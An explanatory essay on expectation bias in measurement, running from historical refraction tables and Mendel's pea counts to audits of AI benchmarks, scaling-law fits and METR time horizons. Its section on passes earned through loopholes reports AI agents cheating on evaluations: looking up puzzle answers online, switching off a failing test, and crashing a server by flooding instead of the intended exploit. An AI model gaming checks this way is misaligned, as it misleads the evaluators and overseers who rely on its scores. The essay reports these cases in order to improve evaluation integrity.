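The English mathematician Thomas Harriot wanted a sound basis for a theory of burning glasses and the rainbow. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Harriot (or Harlot), Thomas* (2008), he began to measure refraction in water and glass in 1597 and soon found the tables attributed to Witelo inaccurate. About 1601 he discovered that a quantity he called the *extensa*, essentially the refractive index, is the same at every angle of incidence, so he could calculate the refraction for every degree. His index was 1.335 for water and 1.556 for glass.

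The table below shows the angle in water that each man's work gives. The Harriot column uses the sine law with his index for water, and the last column uses it with the earlier index of 1.33.

| Angle in air | Witelo's table | Kepler's rule | Harriot's index | Sine law, 1.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 7.75° | 7.6° | 7.5° | 7.5° |
| 20° | 15.5° | 15.0° | 14.8° | 14.9° |
| 30° | 22.5° | 22.2° | 22.0° | 22.1° |
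| 40° | 29° | 29.0° | 28.8° | 28.9° |
| 50° | 35° | 35.2° | 35.0° | 35.2° |
| 60° | 40.5° | 40.9° | 40.4° | 40.6° |
| 70° | 45.5° | 45.8° | 44.7° | 45.0° |
| 80° | 50° | 50.0° | 47.5° | 47.8° |

A new measurement at 80° reveals the error there, but anyone who tested the table only at 40°, 50° and 60° would have found the old figures correct to within a quarter of a degree. Measuring again also shows only that a figure is wrong, not why, so Harriot could not tell from his readings whether the faults came from adjustment, bad glass or a careless scribe. Kepler's pattern shows which it was.

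The adjusted table also obscured the sine law, which Harriot found with better numbers. If Kepler had thought to divide the sines of Witelo's angles, he would have got 1.29 at 10°, 1.28 at 20°, 1.34 at 50° and 1.29 at 80°, and would have had little reason to suspect that the ratio was constant.

Kepler had guessed that Ptolemy's table was doctored. Harriot, the only man in Europe known to have had the correct law of refraction at the time, never published it. In 1606 he sent Kepler refraction angles and specific weights for thirteen substances but did not tell him the law.

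Ibn Sahl, a mathematician in Baghdad, gave a correct geometrical form of the law of refraction in about 984, in a treatise on burning instruments. He did not express it as a ratio of sines, and later Arabic scholars did not take it up. In the Netherlands, Willebrord Snell wrote his version in the 1620s, and René Descartes published his in 1637. According to Cosmos Magazine's *Refracted Glory*, no evidence survives that Snell measured any angles, whereas Harriot left many pages that show how he worked. Raynaud thinks the whole dispute over priority is anachronistic. He argues that none of these men stated the law as a physicist would today, with sines and refractive indices, and that Descartes was working within the old theory of proportions.

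That theory could still mislead. In 1554 Francesco Maurolico, a Sicilian mathematician, concluded that the ratio of the angle of incidence to the bending is always 8 to 3, which makes the ratio of the angle of incidence to the angle of refraction 8 to 5. Ptolemy's own readings had refuted this kind of fixed proportion. Maurolico said he had confirmed the figure by experiment with a crystal sphere, but Raynaud observes that he never tested whether the ratio stays the same when the angle changes. For a crystal with an index of 1.6, his rule would be nearly right at small angles but off by 12° at 80°. In 1637 Fermat remarked that experience seemed to prove the rule false.

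### Agreement that is too close

If a theory predicts irregular numbers, data adjusted to fit it will be irregular too, but they may lie closer to the prediction than chance should allow. Detecting this requires knowing how large the random errors should be.

The usual tool is a sum called chi-squared. Barlow, in *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, writes it in this form:

χ² = Σ ((*y* − *f*) / *σ*)²

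For each measurement, *y* is the value found, *f* is the value predicted and *σ* is the stated error, the typical size of a random miss. One divides each miss, *y* − *f*, by *σ*, squares the result and adds up the squares. If the theory and the stated errors are both right, each term averages 1, and the total should be close to the number of degrees of freedom, which is the number of measurements minus the number of quantities the analyst adjusted to make the theory fit.

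Physicists often quote chi-squared per degree of freedom, which should be near 1. A value of 3 usually means that the theory is wrong or that the experimenters have understated their errors. A value far below 1 is just as improbable and means that the measurements agree too well, but most people look only for high values. What counts as too low depends on the amount of data. With 4 degrees of freedom, a ratio of 0.5 or less comes up by chance about a quarter of the time, but with 84 it almost never does.

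In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher reanalysed the pea experiments with which Gregor Mendel had founded genetics seventy years earlier. He found a ratio of chi-squared to degrees of freedom of 0.5, with 84 degrees of freedom. Mendel had crossed plants that differed in a single feature, such as seed colour, and let the hybrids fertilise themselves. Three quarters of the next generation should then show the dominant form. Of 8,023 seeds from one cross, he counted 6,022 with the dominant yellow colour, within five of an exact three quarters. Chance alone would typically produce a miss of about 39.

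A single close count is not evidence of adjustment, and some of Mendel's counts were further off, as expected. But Fisher added up chi-squared across all of Mendel's experiments and got 41.6, where he expected about 84. He put the probability of a fit that close at 7 in 100,000.

His sharper argument concerns a case where Mendel seems to have had the wrong expectation. Plants that show the dominant form are either pure or hybrid, and in theory there should be two hybrids for every pure one. To tell them apart, Mendel grew ten offspring from each plant and counted the parent as pure if all ten showed the dominant form. Each offspring of a hybrid has a three-quarters chance of showing it, so the chance that all ten do is 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%. In a group of 600 plants, about 22 of the 400 hybrids should therefore have been counted as pure, leaving about 378 in the hybrid class. Mendel reported 399,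 which is about 21 more than his method should have given him and only one short of the simple ratio he had in mind.

Fisher concluded that somebody had falsified most of the data to fit Mendel's expectations, and suggested that it might have been an assistant who knew too well what Mendel expected. Geneticists and statisticians have debated this conclusion ever since. Some think Mendel grew more than ten offspring per plant to allow for losses, which would mean that fewer hybrids were misclassified as pure. That would explain the 399, but not why the other results fit so closely.

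Ana Pires and João Branco proposed in 2010 that Mendel sometimes repeated an experiment when the result looked poor, and reported the better one. They showed that this would produce roughly the pattern Fisher found. Mendel's paper gives this some support. He wrote that he repeated the test with the worst ratio, 60 to 40, and got 65 to 35 the second time, though he reported both results. Allan Franklin, a co-editor of the collection on Ptolemy and others discussed above, reviewed the dispute with four colleagues in 2008. They rejected the charge of deliberate fraud, but Franklin accepted that the data are still too good. Both conclusions seem right. The arithmetic shows that something other than chance brought the counts close to the theory, but not whether Mendel forged data or stopped counting when he was satisfied.

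Modern physics has similar cases in which nobody suspects forgery. In 2006 the teams that had studied the Z boson, a heavy, short-lived particle, at CERN and Stanford published their combined results. For decays into two types of quark, they fitted 14 quantities to 105 measurements, which left 91 degrees of freedom. Chi-squared was 53, or 0.58 per degree of freedom. If the stated errors were right and followed a bell curve, agreement this close would happen about once in 2,000 times.

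The most likely explanation is that the stated errors were too large. They include allowances for faults in the detectors and simulations, and careful physicists tend to make such allowances generous. But the teams also knew what the accepted theory predicted and what their rivals had found, so expectation bias could have contributed. Overstated errors and expectation bias can both produce a low chi-squared, so the low value alone cannot show which was responsible.

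### Checking the arithmetic of AI scores

The simplest of these checks on an AI score requires only division. GPQA Diamond is a widely used benchmark of 198 difficult science questions. A model scores 71.2% if it answers 141 correctly and 71.7% if it answers 142 correctly. A single run on all 198 questions, with one point for each correct answer, therefore can't produce a score of 71.5%.

Yet in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that score for its model R1. The score was legitimate because DeepSeek had averaged the results of several answers to each question. Two runs with 141 and 142 correct answers, for instance, average 71.5%. A single run can also give 71.5% if the evaluator throws out five questions as faulty and 138 of the remaining 193 answers are correct. A score that is impossible for a single run on the full set is therefore a reason to ask how many runs there were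 and which questions counted. If the evaluator reports such a run, either the score or the description is wrong.

Nicholas Brown and James Heathers introduced the same check to psychology in 2016. Of the 71 articles they could check, 36 reported at least one average that was impossible for the stated number of participants. Many such mismatches have ordinary causes, such as a typing error or a participant who skipped a question.

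The check becomes weaker as the number of answers grows. A score with one decimal place can take 1,001 values from 0 to 100%. A single run on 198 questions can produce only 199 of them, so the check would catch about four out of five invented scores. With five runs there are 990 answers, and nearly every value becomes possible. A biased evaluator can also pass the check easily by running the test ten times and publishing the best result, or by rewriting the prompt until the score looks right. In both cases, the score is a real fraction of 198.

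Testing for excess agreement is harder with AI scores than with Mendel's pea counts, because the size of the random error is less obvious. For a score of about 71% on 198 questions, the textbook formula gives an error of 3.2 percentage points, which is the scatter expected if each laboratory drew its own questions from a large pool. But suppose several laboratories test the same model on the same 198 questions, and the model always gets 130 right, always gets 48 wrong, and has an even chance of getting each of the other 20 right. Its score will vary by only about 1.1 points from run to run. An analyst who used the textbook error would find a chi-squared of about 0.12 per degree of freedom, far lower than Mendel's, even though every laboratory had reported honestly.

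To calculate the right error, the analyst needs item-level data, which record what the model answered to each question in each run and how the grader marked it. A published percentage doesn't include these details. Item-level data show her which questions the model answers reliably and which it guesses. She can also use them to recompute the score, find questions that the evaluator left out, and check whether doubtful answers were marked more leniently for one model than for another.

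Even complete records cover only the runs that the evaluator chose to keep. Retesting the model independently can help, as measuring refraction anew did for Harriot, but only if the new tester knows the original settings.

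## Checking only the results that surprise

An evaluator can keep every run, report every score truthfully and still publish a biased result, because she also decides where to look for mistakes. Any long analysis contains mistakes, and if she looks for them only when a result surprises her, she will correct those that moved results away from her expectations and leave those that moved them closer. Mendel may have done a little of this when he repeated the pea test whose ratio was furthest from what he expected.

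### Stopping when the answer looks right

Barlow describes a habit among particle physicists. They extract a result from their data, compare it with the accepted theory or with earlier experiments, and look for a bug in the analysis if the two disagree. "You will probably find one," he remarks. They fix it, compare again, and carry on until the agreement is acceptable. Barlow objects to using agreement as the stopping rule, because agreement doesn't show that the errors are gone. He argues that they should stop when they honestly believe they have dealt with every substantial error.

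Suppose the accepted value of some quantity is 100 and the true value is 104. A physicist's analysis contains two bugs, one that raises her result by 3 and one that lowers it by 3, so her first result is 104. This looks too high to her. She searches, finds the bug that raised it, and gets 101, which is close enough to the accepted value for her to publish. She fixed a real bug, but the fix moved her result from the right value to a wrong one. Had she found the other bug first, she would have got 107 and kept searching.

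In *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, the physicist Aaron Roodman argues that agreement with earlier results doesn't show whether a measurement is sound. He recommends other checks, such as whether the result stays the same in different parts of the data. His claim is slightly too strong. If many good experiments have found 100, a result of 150 probably means that something is wrong. It is sensible to look for the error, but harmful not to look equally hard for errors when the result is 101.

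### The charge of the electron and the history plots

The best-known example is the charge of the electron, which the physicist Robert Millikan measured in the 1910s by watching charged oil drops move between metal plates. His value was about 0.6% too low, several times his stated error, because he used too low a figure for the viscosity of air. In a 1974 speech, the physicist Richard Feynman said that later values had risen in small steps. Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, quotes his explanation. Experimenters who got a number well above Millikan's looked for a reason it might be wrong, but when their number was closer to his, "they didn't look so hard".

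Feynman's story illustrates one-sided checking very well, but it is weak evidence that Millikan's successors did it. Feynman gave no figures and named no experimenters, and the correction to Millikan's value came largely from a different method. From the late 1920s, physicists who worked out the charge from X-ray measurements of crystals got higher values, and in the 1930s they traced the disagreement to Millikan's figure for the viscosity of air. Anyone who repeated the oil-drop experiment with that figure would have got a low answer even without bias.

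A 2005 review by Joshua Klein and Roodman, which Golub discusses, gives better evidence. They plotted successive measurements of four quantities in nuclear and particle physics, alongside the published average at the time of each measurement and the value accepted in 2005. Independent measurements should scatter around the true value, and the 2005 value is the best available estimate of it. But the measurements agreed better with the averages published when they were made. Chi-squared calculated from those averages was only about half as large as that calculated from the 2005 values.

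Golub objects that the large shifts in these plots coincide with large improvements in accuracy, which suggests that experimenters had adopted a new technique. Experiments that use the same old technique may share a fault, as the oil-drop experiments did, and their results will then cluster around a wrong value even if the experimenters are honest. Klein and Roodman themselves wrote that they could not say conclusively whether bias had influenced the measurements.

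But the timing of the shifts doesn't show which explanation is right. A physicist with a much better instrument is also more confident about contradicting the published average, so large shifts would accompany new techniques under either explanation. The small steps are better evidence. Barlow points to histories collected by the Particle Data Group, which combines measurements from the whole field. Some values change significantly over the years, but never by more than one standard deviation, the typical size of a random miss, at a time. An honest new result should miss by more than that about a third of the time, so there is only about a 2% chance that ten in a row would not. A shared fault would shift all the results together without bringing them closer to one another.

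Overstated errors would, though. Roodman calls these histories "curious", but the Particle Data Group covers so many quantities that a few of their histories should look curious by chance. The plots therefore make bias plausible but don't prove it. Roodman's overall impression is that bias does occur in particle physics, while Golub finds surprisingly little evidence for it.

Golub also reprints a recollection by the physicist B. Richter, who had looked for a rare decay of a particle called the pion. An earlier experiment had put the rate at no more than about one in a million, so his group concentrated on removing false signals. Then he heard that physicists at CERN had found a rate of about one in ten thousand. He changed a timing setting and saw the signal, which he could have seen on the first day. Golub uses the story to argue against hiding results from experimenters, but nothing in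 it suggests that anyone had hidden anything from Richter, who had trusted a published number that was wrong.

### A grader that errs both ways

The same thing can happen when an evaluator checks the grading of an AI benchmark. Suppose a model attempts 500 tasks and truly solves 350 of them, or 70%. The automatic grader is wrong 10% of the time in each direction, so it marks 35 of the 350 correct solutions as failures and 15 of the 150 incorrect ones as passes. This leaves 330 passes and a score of 66%.

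The evaluator expected about 75%. Since 66% looks low, she asks experts to go through the 170 solutions marked as failures. They find the 35 correct solutions, and the score rises to 73%. That looks about right to her, so she stops checking.

| What the experts audit | What they correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 66% |
| Marked failures only | 35 failures become passes | 73% |
| Marked passes only | 15 passes become failures | 63% |
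| Everything | Both | 70% |

Every correction in the table is right. The bias comes entirely from the choice of which answers to audit, and that choice depends on what the evaluator hoped to see. If a score of 65% or higher would require the developer to add expensive protections, its staff may find 66% suspiciously high and audit the passes instead. They would then report 63% and release the model without the protections.

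A failures-only audit also leaves weak models' scores more overstated than strong models' scores, because a weak model has more incorrect solutions for the grader to pass by mistake. With the same grader, a model that solves 50 of the 500 tasks scores 18%, and auditing its failures raises that to 19%, though its true score is 10%. A model that solves 450 scores 82%, and the audit raises that to 91%, one point above its true score of 90%.

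### Audits of coding benchmarks

Real audits of AI benchmarks have found far more faults than this, and how the auditors chose what to review matters as much as how many faults they found. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, each based on a bug that somebody fixed in public software. The model receives the code and a description of the bug, and hidden tests check whether its fix works. OpenAI had already cleaned this benchmark once, in 2024, when it had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier version and kept the best 500.

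According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the top score on the benchmark rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wondered whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It chose 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a detail that a correct fix did not need, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One task described a single problem, but its tests came from a fix for three.

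The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model had trouble with them. The error rate for the whole benchmark is at least 16.4% (82 of 500 tasks), and could be higher because the engineers did not review the other 362. If one of those had a test too lax to catch a bad repair, o3 could have passed it every time, and the audit would have missed the flaw.

OpenAI did examine some passes, but these were surprising too. Its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a new parameter that the description did not ask for, yet the model's written reasoning included the parameter's name and roughly the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI took this as a sign of contamination, meaning that the model's training data had included the material. It then used another model to question three models from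 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks, and found that all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

OpenAI responded by giving up the benchmark, so the company's one-sided choice of tasks did little harm. That choice would have done more harm if OpenAI had repaired the 82 tasks, left the contaminated passes in place and published higher scores.

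OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes this audit, which selected tasks for review better than the earlier one did. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken, or 27.4%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

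This time the reviewers also looked for tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers named this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the tasks, and the agents did so for 4.1%. Models were also passing some broken tasks, as we can infer from their scores. The best models had reached 80.3%, so they failed fewer than 20% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

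The engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the filter let through, so the number of faults it missed is unknown. If one in ten of those tasks were broken, the engineers' figure would rise from 34% to 40%.

### An exam made of questions that models failed

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, was built using one-sided checking. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain that they tried every proposed question on several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly, and only these went to human reviewers.

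This is a reasonable way to make a hard exam, but it also keeps questions whose answer key is wrong. A model that solves such a question correctly is marked wrong, so the question survives. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 have a wrong answer in the key, and the models can solve 80% of the questions. Of the 950 sound questions, 190 survive. Nearly all of the 50 faulty ones also survive, so their share rises from 5% to about 21%.

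The human reviewers were supposed to remove wrong answers. But according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. The research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to compare the biology and chemistry answers with the published literature, and concluded that about 29% were wrong or misleading.

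Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the reasoning supplied with it. Several models also attempted each question eight times, to show where they persistently disagreed with the answer key. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions affected only the reasoning, which doesn't count toward the score, but others reversed the answer. One question asked how often a large model would accept the words proposed by a helper model identical to it. The original answer was less than always, because of tiny differences in how the hardware does the arithmetic, but in theory the large model would always accept them.

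The corrections raised the models' scores by roughly 7 to 10 points on average. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, rose from 40.4% to 48.2%. On the questions where the team had changed the problem or the answer, GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. The seven models for which the team lists scores stayed in the same order.

Reviewing every question is much better than reviewing only the failures, but this audit was still slightly biased toward raising scores, because a wrong key is easier to notice when the models persistently disagree with it than when they happen to match it. There were probably few wrong keys that the models matched, since the exam's makers had removed questions that models seemed to get right, so most of the rise in scores is likely to be real. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, and two of the eight models they tested were Alibaba's own. The one whose scores they list,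 Qwen3-Max-Thinking, gained 8.2 points, no more than its rivals typically did.

### Passes earned through loopholes

An undeserved pass is easy to overlook because it doesn't seem to need explaining. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), searched its own test records for such passes. The tests were of agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line or a web connection. CAISI sorts these passes into two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent obtains information during the test that it would not have in the real situation. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task.

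CAISI found cases of solution contamination on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the agent must break into a system and retrieve a secret string. Many of the puzzles come from old competitions, and former contestants have posted the solutions online. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 looked up the answer on the web, and one in which o3 did. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks with repairs that satisfied the tests but would not have worked in practice. In one, it switched off the check that was failing. On another benchmark, GPT-4o was supposed to disable a server by using a particular security flaw, but instead flooded it with random data until it stopped responding.

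CAISI calls this cheating. A pass counts as cheating if the model solved the task in a way the evaluator did not intend, because the score then no longer measures what she thinks it measures. Cheating also puts models that keep to the intended task at a disadvantage. NIST's *Background* to the investigation explains that the word does not imply that the model broke a stated rule or should have known better.

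On most of CAISI's benchmarks, successful cheating was fairly rare, although attempts were much more common. Others have found larger effects. NIST reports that the testing company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers, and that their performance fell by about 15% when the company blocked a website that hosts many of the benchmarks. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that models could pass only by cheating, and some leading models cheated on most of them.

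CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it gave each one to three AI reviewers, along with a list of known tricks and the intended solution (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). Each reviewer rated its confidence that cheating had occurred from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted a case if the average was at least 5. People then checked every successful case that CAISI reported.

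This search could only lower a score, because CAISI was looking for passes to disqualify. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* analysed 6,390 transcripts for problems including refusals and faulty tools, which can make a model fail tasks it is able to solve. An evaluator who wants an accurate score needs to look for both false passes and false failures.

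### When checking increases confidence in a wrong answer

Even a person who checks every answer may check one-sidedly, looking for support and treating the lack of a contradiction as proof. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people checking an AI model's answers on subjects they did not know well. They gave each of 106 freelance workers in the United Kingdom 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language.

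The participants first stated how likely they thought each answer was. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, with a warning that the model was usually but not always right, and gave a new estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI, they gave a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

The model answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants answered 74% correctly without the list and 73% with it, so the list did not help, and neither group did better than someone who always accepted the model's answer. In an earlier experiment with 192 people and an older model, participants who could question the model freely were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone.

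In both groups of the main study, participants' average confidence in the model's answer rose after they did their research, even when the answer was wrong. It rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. Their written comments suggest an explanation, since several had found nothing that contradicted the model and took this as a sign that it was right.

That inference is partly justified. Suppose a participant is 75% sure of the model's answer, and that her research would expose a wrong answer 30% of the time and never cast doubt on a right one. If she finds nothing, she should become about 81% sure. But when the answer is wrong, she will sometimes find the contradiction and drop to zero, so her average confidence in wrong answers should fall to about 57%. The participants' average went up, which suggests they gave too much weight to finding nothing.

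The evidence is limited. The model got only 12 questions wrong, and Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance. Everyone saw the model's answer before starting the research, so there was no comparison with people who researched the question without it. Perhaps the web is misleading on these 12 questions. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggested research questions would have helped a layperson find the right answer. Recchia and colleagues accept that the effect may be weaker among experts, or with better methods of checking.

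### Auditing a random sample

The remedy for one-sided checking is to audit passes and failures alike, and to choose them at random. In the example of the 500 tasks, the evaluator could draw 50 of the 330 marked passes and 50 of the 170 marked failures. Experts might find that 2 of the passes are undeserved, or 4%, and that 10 of the failures are correct solutions, or 20%. She then applies these rates to the whole benchmark:

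66% × (1 − 0.04) + 34% × 0.20 ≈ 70%

Random sampling would typically move this estimate by two or three points either way, but would not bias it toward the answer she expected. Auditing all 170 failures takes more work and gives 73% every time. The experts should also judge each solution before they learn how the grader marked it, so that they don't just look for reasons to agree.

Random samples are poor at finding rare loopholes. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating. If 5 of the 330 passes came from a loophole, a random sample of 50 passes would miss all five 44% of the time. Those five passes change the score by only one point, but the loophole would remain open for the next model, which might use it more often. An evaluator therefore has good reason to search every transcript for loopholes as well. If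 she plans to use what she finds to correct the score, she should search the failures just as thoroughly for broken tools and unfair tests.

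## Fitting AI results to an assumed curve

An evaluator who has audited her scores fairly can still make mistakes when she fits a trend to them. AI researchers often draw a curve through the results of past models and use it to predict the next model's results.

Fitting a curve to data is ordinary science. The analyst chooses a type of curve, such as a straight line or a parabola, and calculates which curve of that type runs closest to the data. The data stay unchanged, so anyone can see how far each point lies from the curve, and later readers can find the mistake if the curve is wrong. Moving the points onto the curve, as Ptolemy did, or leaving out those that don't fit is different, because later readers may then fit a new rule to the altered data, as Kepler did.

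### Where two curves part

A wrong curve can go undetected for a long time if all the data come from a range where it nearly agrees with the right one. The table below compares the quadratic rule behind Ptolemy's water table with the sine law, using a refractive index of 1.333.

| Angle in air | Ptolemy's quadratic | Sine law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 8.0° | 7.5° | 0.5° |
| 30° | 22.5° | 22.0° | 0.5° |
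| 50° | 35.0° | 35.1° | −0.1° |
| 70° | 45.5° | 44.8° | 0.7° |
| 80° | 50.0° | 47.6° | 2.4° |
| 90° | 54.0° | 48.6° | 5.4° |

Between 10° and 70° the two curves differ by less than 0.8°, which is hard to see on a disk that reads to half a degree. An honest observer who stopped at 70° would have had little reason to reject the quadratic. At 90°, where the line of sight runs along the water's surface and Ptolemy's table has no entry, the curves are more than 5° apart.

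### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well an AI model will perform from the resources its developer spends on training it. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's DeepMind fitted one to more than 400 training runs, in a study usually called Chinchilla after the model they built with it. Their formula was:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the amount of training text, counted in tokens (words or parts of words). *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text. Hoffmann's team chose the form of the equation, then adjusted its five constants to bring the predicted losses as close as possible to the measured ones. They got 0.339 for α, so multiplying the number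 of parameters by ten divides the second term by about 2.2. Using this formula means assuming that this factor is the same for a tiny model and an enormous one.

The constants also determine how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. If training compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, the best number of parameters is proportional to the budget raised to the power β/(α + β). With the team's value of 0.285 for β, this exponent is about 0.46, so a developer with 100 times the budget should use about 8 times the parameters and 12 times the text. With an exponent of 0.5, both would increase tenfold.

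Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce this fit. Without the original data, they reconstructed 240 of the points from a published graph. The published constants fitted these points badly and conflicted with two other methods in Hoffmann's study, which had both given an exponent close to 0.5. Rounding caused part of the trouble. Hoffmann's team had printed β as 0.28, but Besiroglu and colleagues found a more precise value, 0.2849, in comments in the source file of the Hoffmann paper. For 100 billion tokens, the rounding alone changes the predicted loss by about 0.04.

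The stated margin of error was also far too small. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that Hoffmann's team would have needed more than 600,000 training runs to justify it. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirmed this with points recovered from the graph. The range for the exponent should have been about 0.045 wide, but Hoffmann's team reported about 0.001.

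The same paper offers an innocent explanation for the narrow range, a time-saving shortcut that reproduces it. An analyst can estimate the error with the bootstrap, in which she draws many random samples from her own data, refits the curve to each and sees how much the answer varies. If she saves time by starting each new fit from the original answer, the answer may barely move, so the error looks tiny.

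None of this is evidence that anyone altered the Chinchilla data to match expectations. Besiroglu and colleagues' own fit gave an exponent near 0.5, as the Chinchilla study's other two methods had, so the mistake had moved the result away from what the team had reason to expect, the opposite of what expectation bias would do. The study's main advice, to increase parameters and text together, still held after the correction.

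Bias could still enter through the many choices in a fit. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found differences in equations, training methods and fitting procedures that could lead to significantly different conclusions. Many of the papers left out details needed to repeat the work. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law* (2025) lists three choices that can each change the fitted law: the program that searches for the best constants, the penalty it applies to large misses, and its starting values. A researcher who tried several combinations and kept the one with the expected exponent would introduce expectation bias without changing the data. *(Mis)Fitting* doesn't show that anyone did this, but readers can't rule it out when a paper omits the details.

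Selection is a greater danger when researchers predict scores on particular tasks, such as arithmetic or translation, because those scores don't always improve smoothly as loss falls. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that performance closely followed the expected straight line, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. A developer who published only the tasks in that 39% would make scaling look far more reliable than it is. Lourie and colleagues do not accuse anyone of this, and they could count the failures only because other researchers had made them available.

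### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit, measures the ability of AI models in human working time. Kwa and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure.

METR uses a set of 228 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest up to 30 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to complete the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow worker than an ordinary average would. For 29% of the tasks, it has no valid human time and uses an expert's estimate instead. An AI model attempts each task, usually six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

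METR next fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from almost certain success on very short tasks to almost certain failure on very long ones:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. METR fits *h* and *k* separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The constant *k* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, *h* is about 12 hours and *k* works out at about 0.6. The curve therefore predicts that the model will succeed on about 75% of two-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take about 70 minutes.

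The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. A model with that horizon doesn't have an even chance on every 12-hour task. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

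METR calculates a doubling time by plotting the horizons of the best models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, and fitting a straight line. If the line rises from 30 minutes to four hours in a year, the horizon has doubled three times, or once every four months. In the original paper, METR found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

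METR therefore assumes two kinds of curve, an S-shape for each model and an exponential for the trend. But Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR doesn't use release dates to calculate the horizons. The rapid growth comes from the test results, unlike the constant second differences in Ptolemy's tables, which he introduced himself.

### New tasks and a corrected mistake

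METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It generally removed or revised a task because the instructions were confusing, the scoring program had errors, or a model could easily cheat. METR then estimated the horizons of 14 models again, including these:

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
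|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

All the new estimates in the table except the one for the November version of GPT-4 fall within the old margins of error. But the estimates fell for early models and rose for later ones, so the line became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

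METR could have steepened the trend by choosing which tasks to add. It admits it had no rigid rule for choosing them, and thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones. There is no evidence that it picked them to steepen the trend. They came from an existing collection and passed METR's quality checks after the first paper, and METR published the data for both versions.

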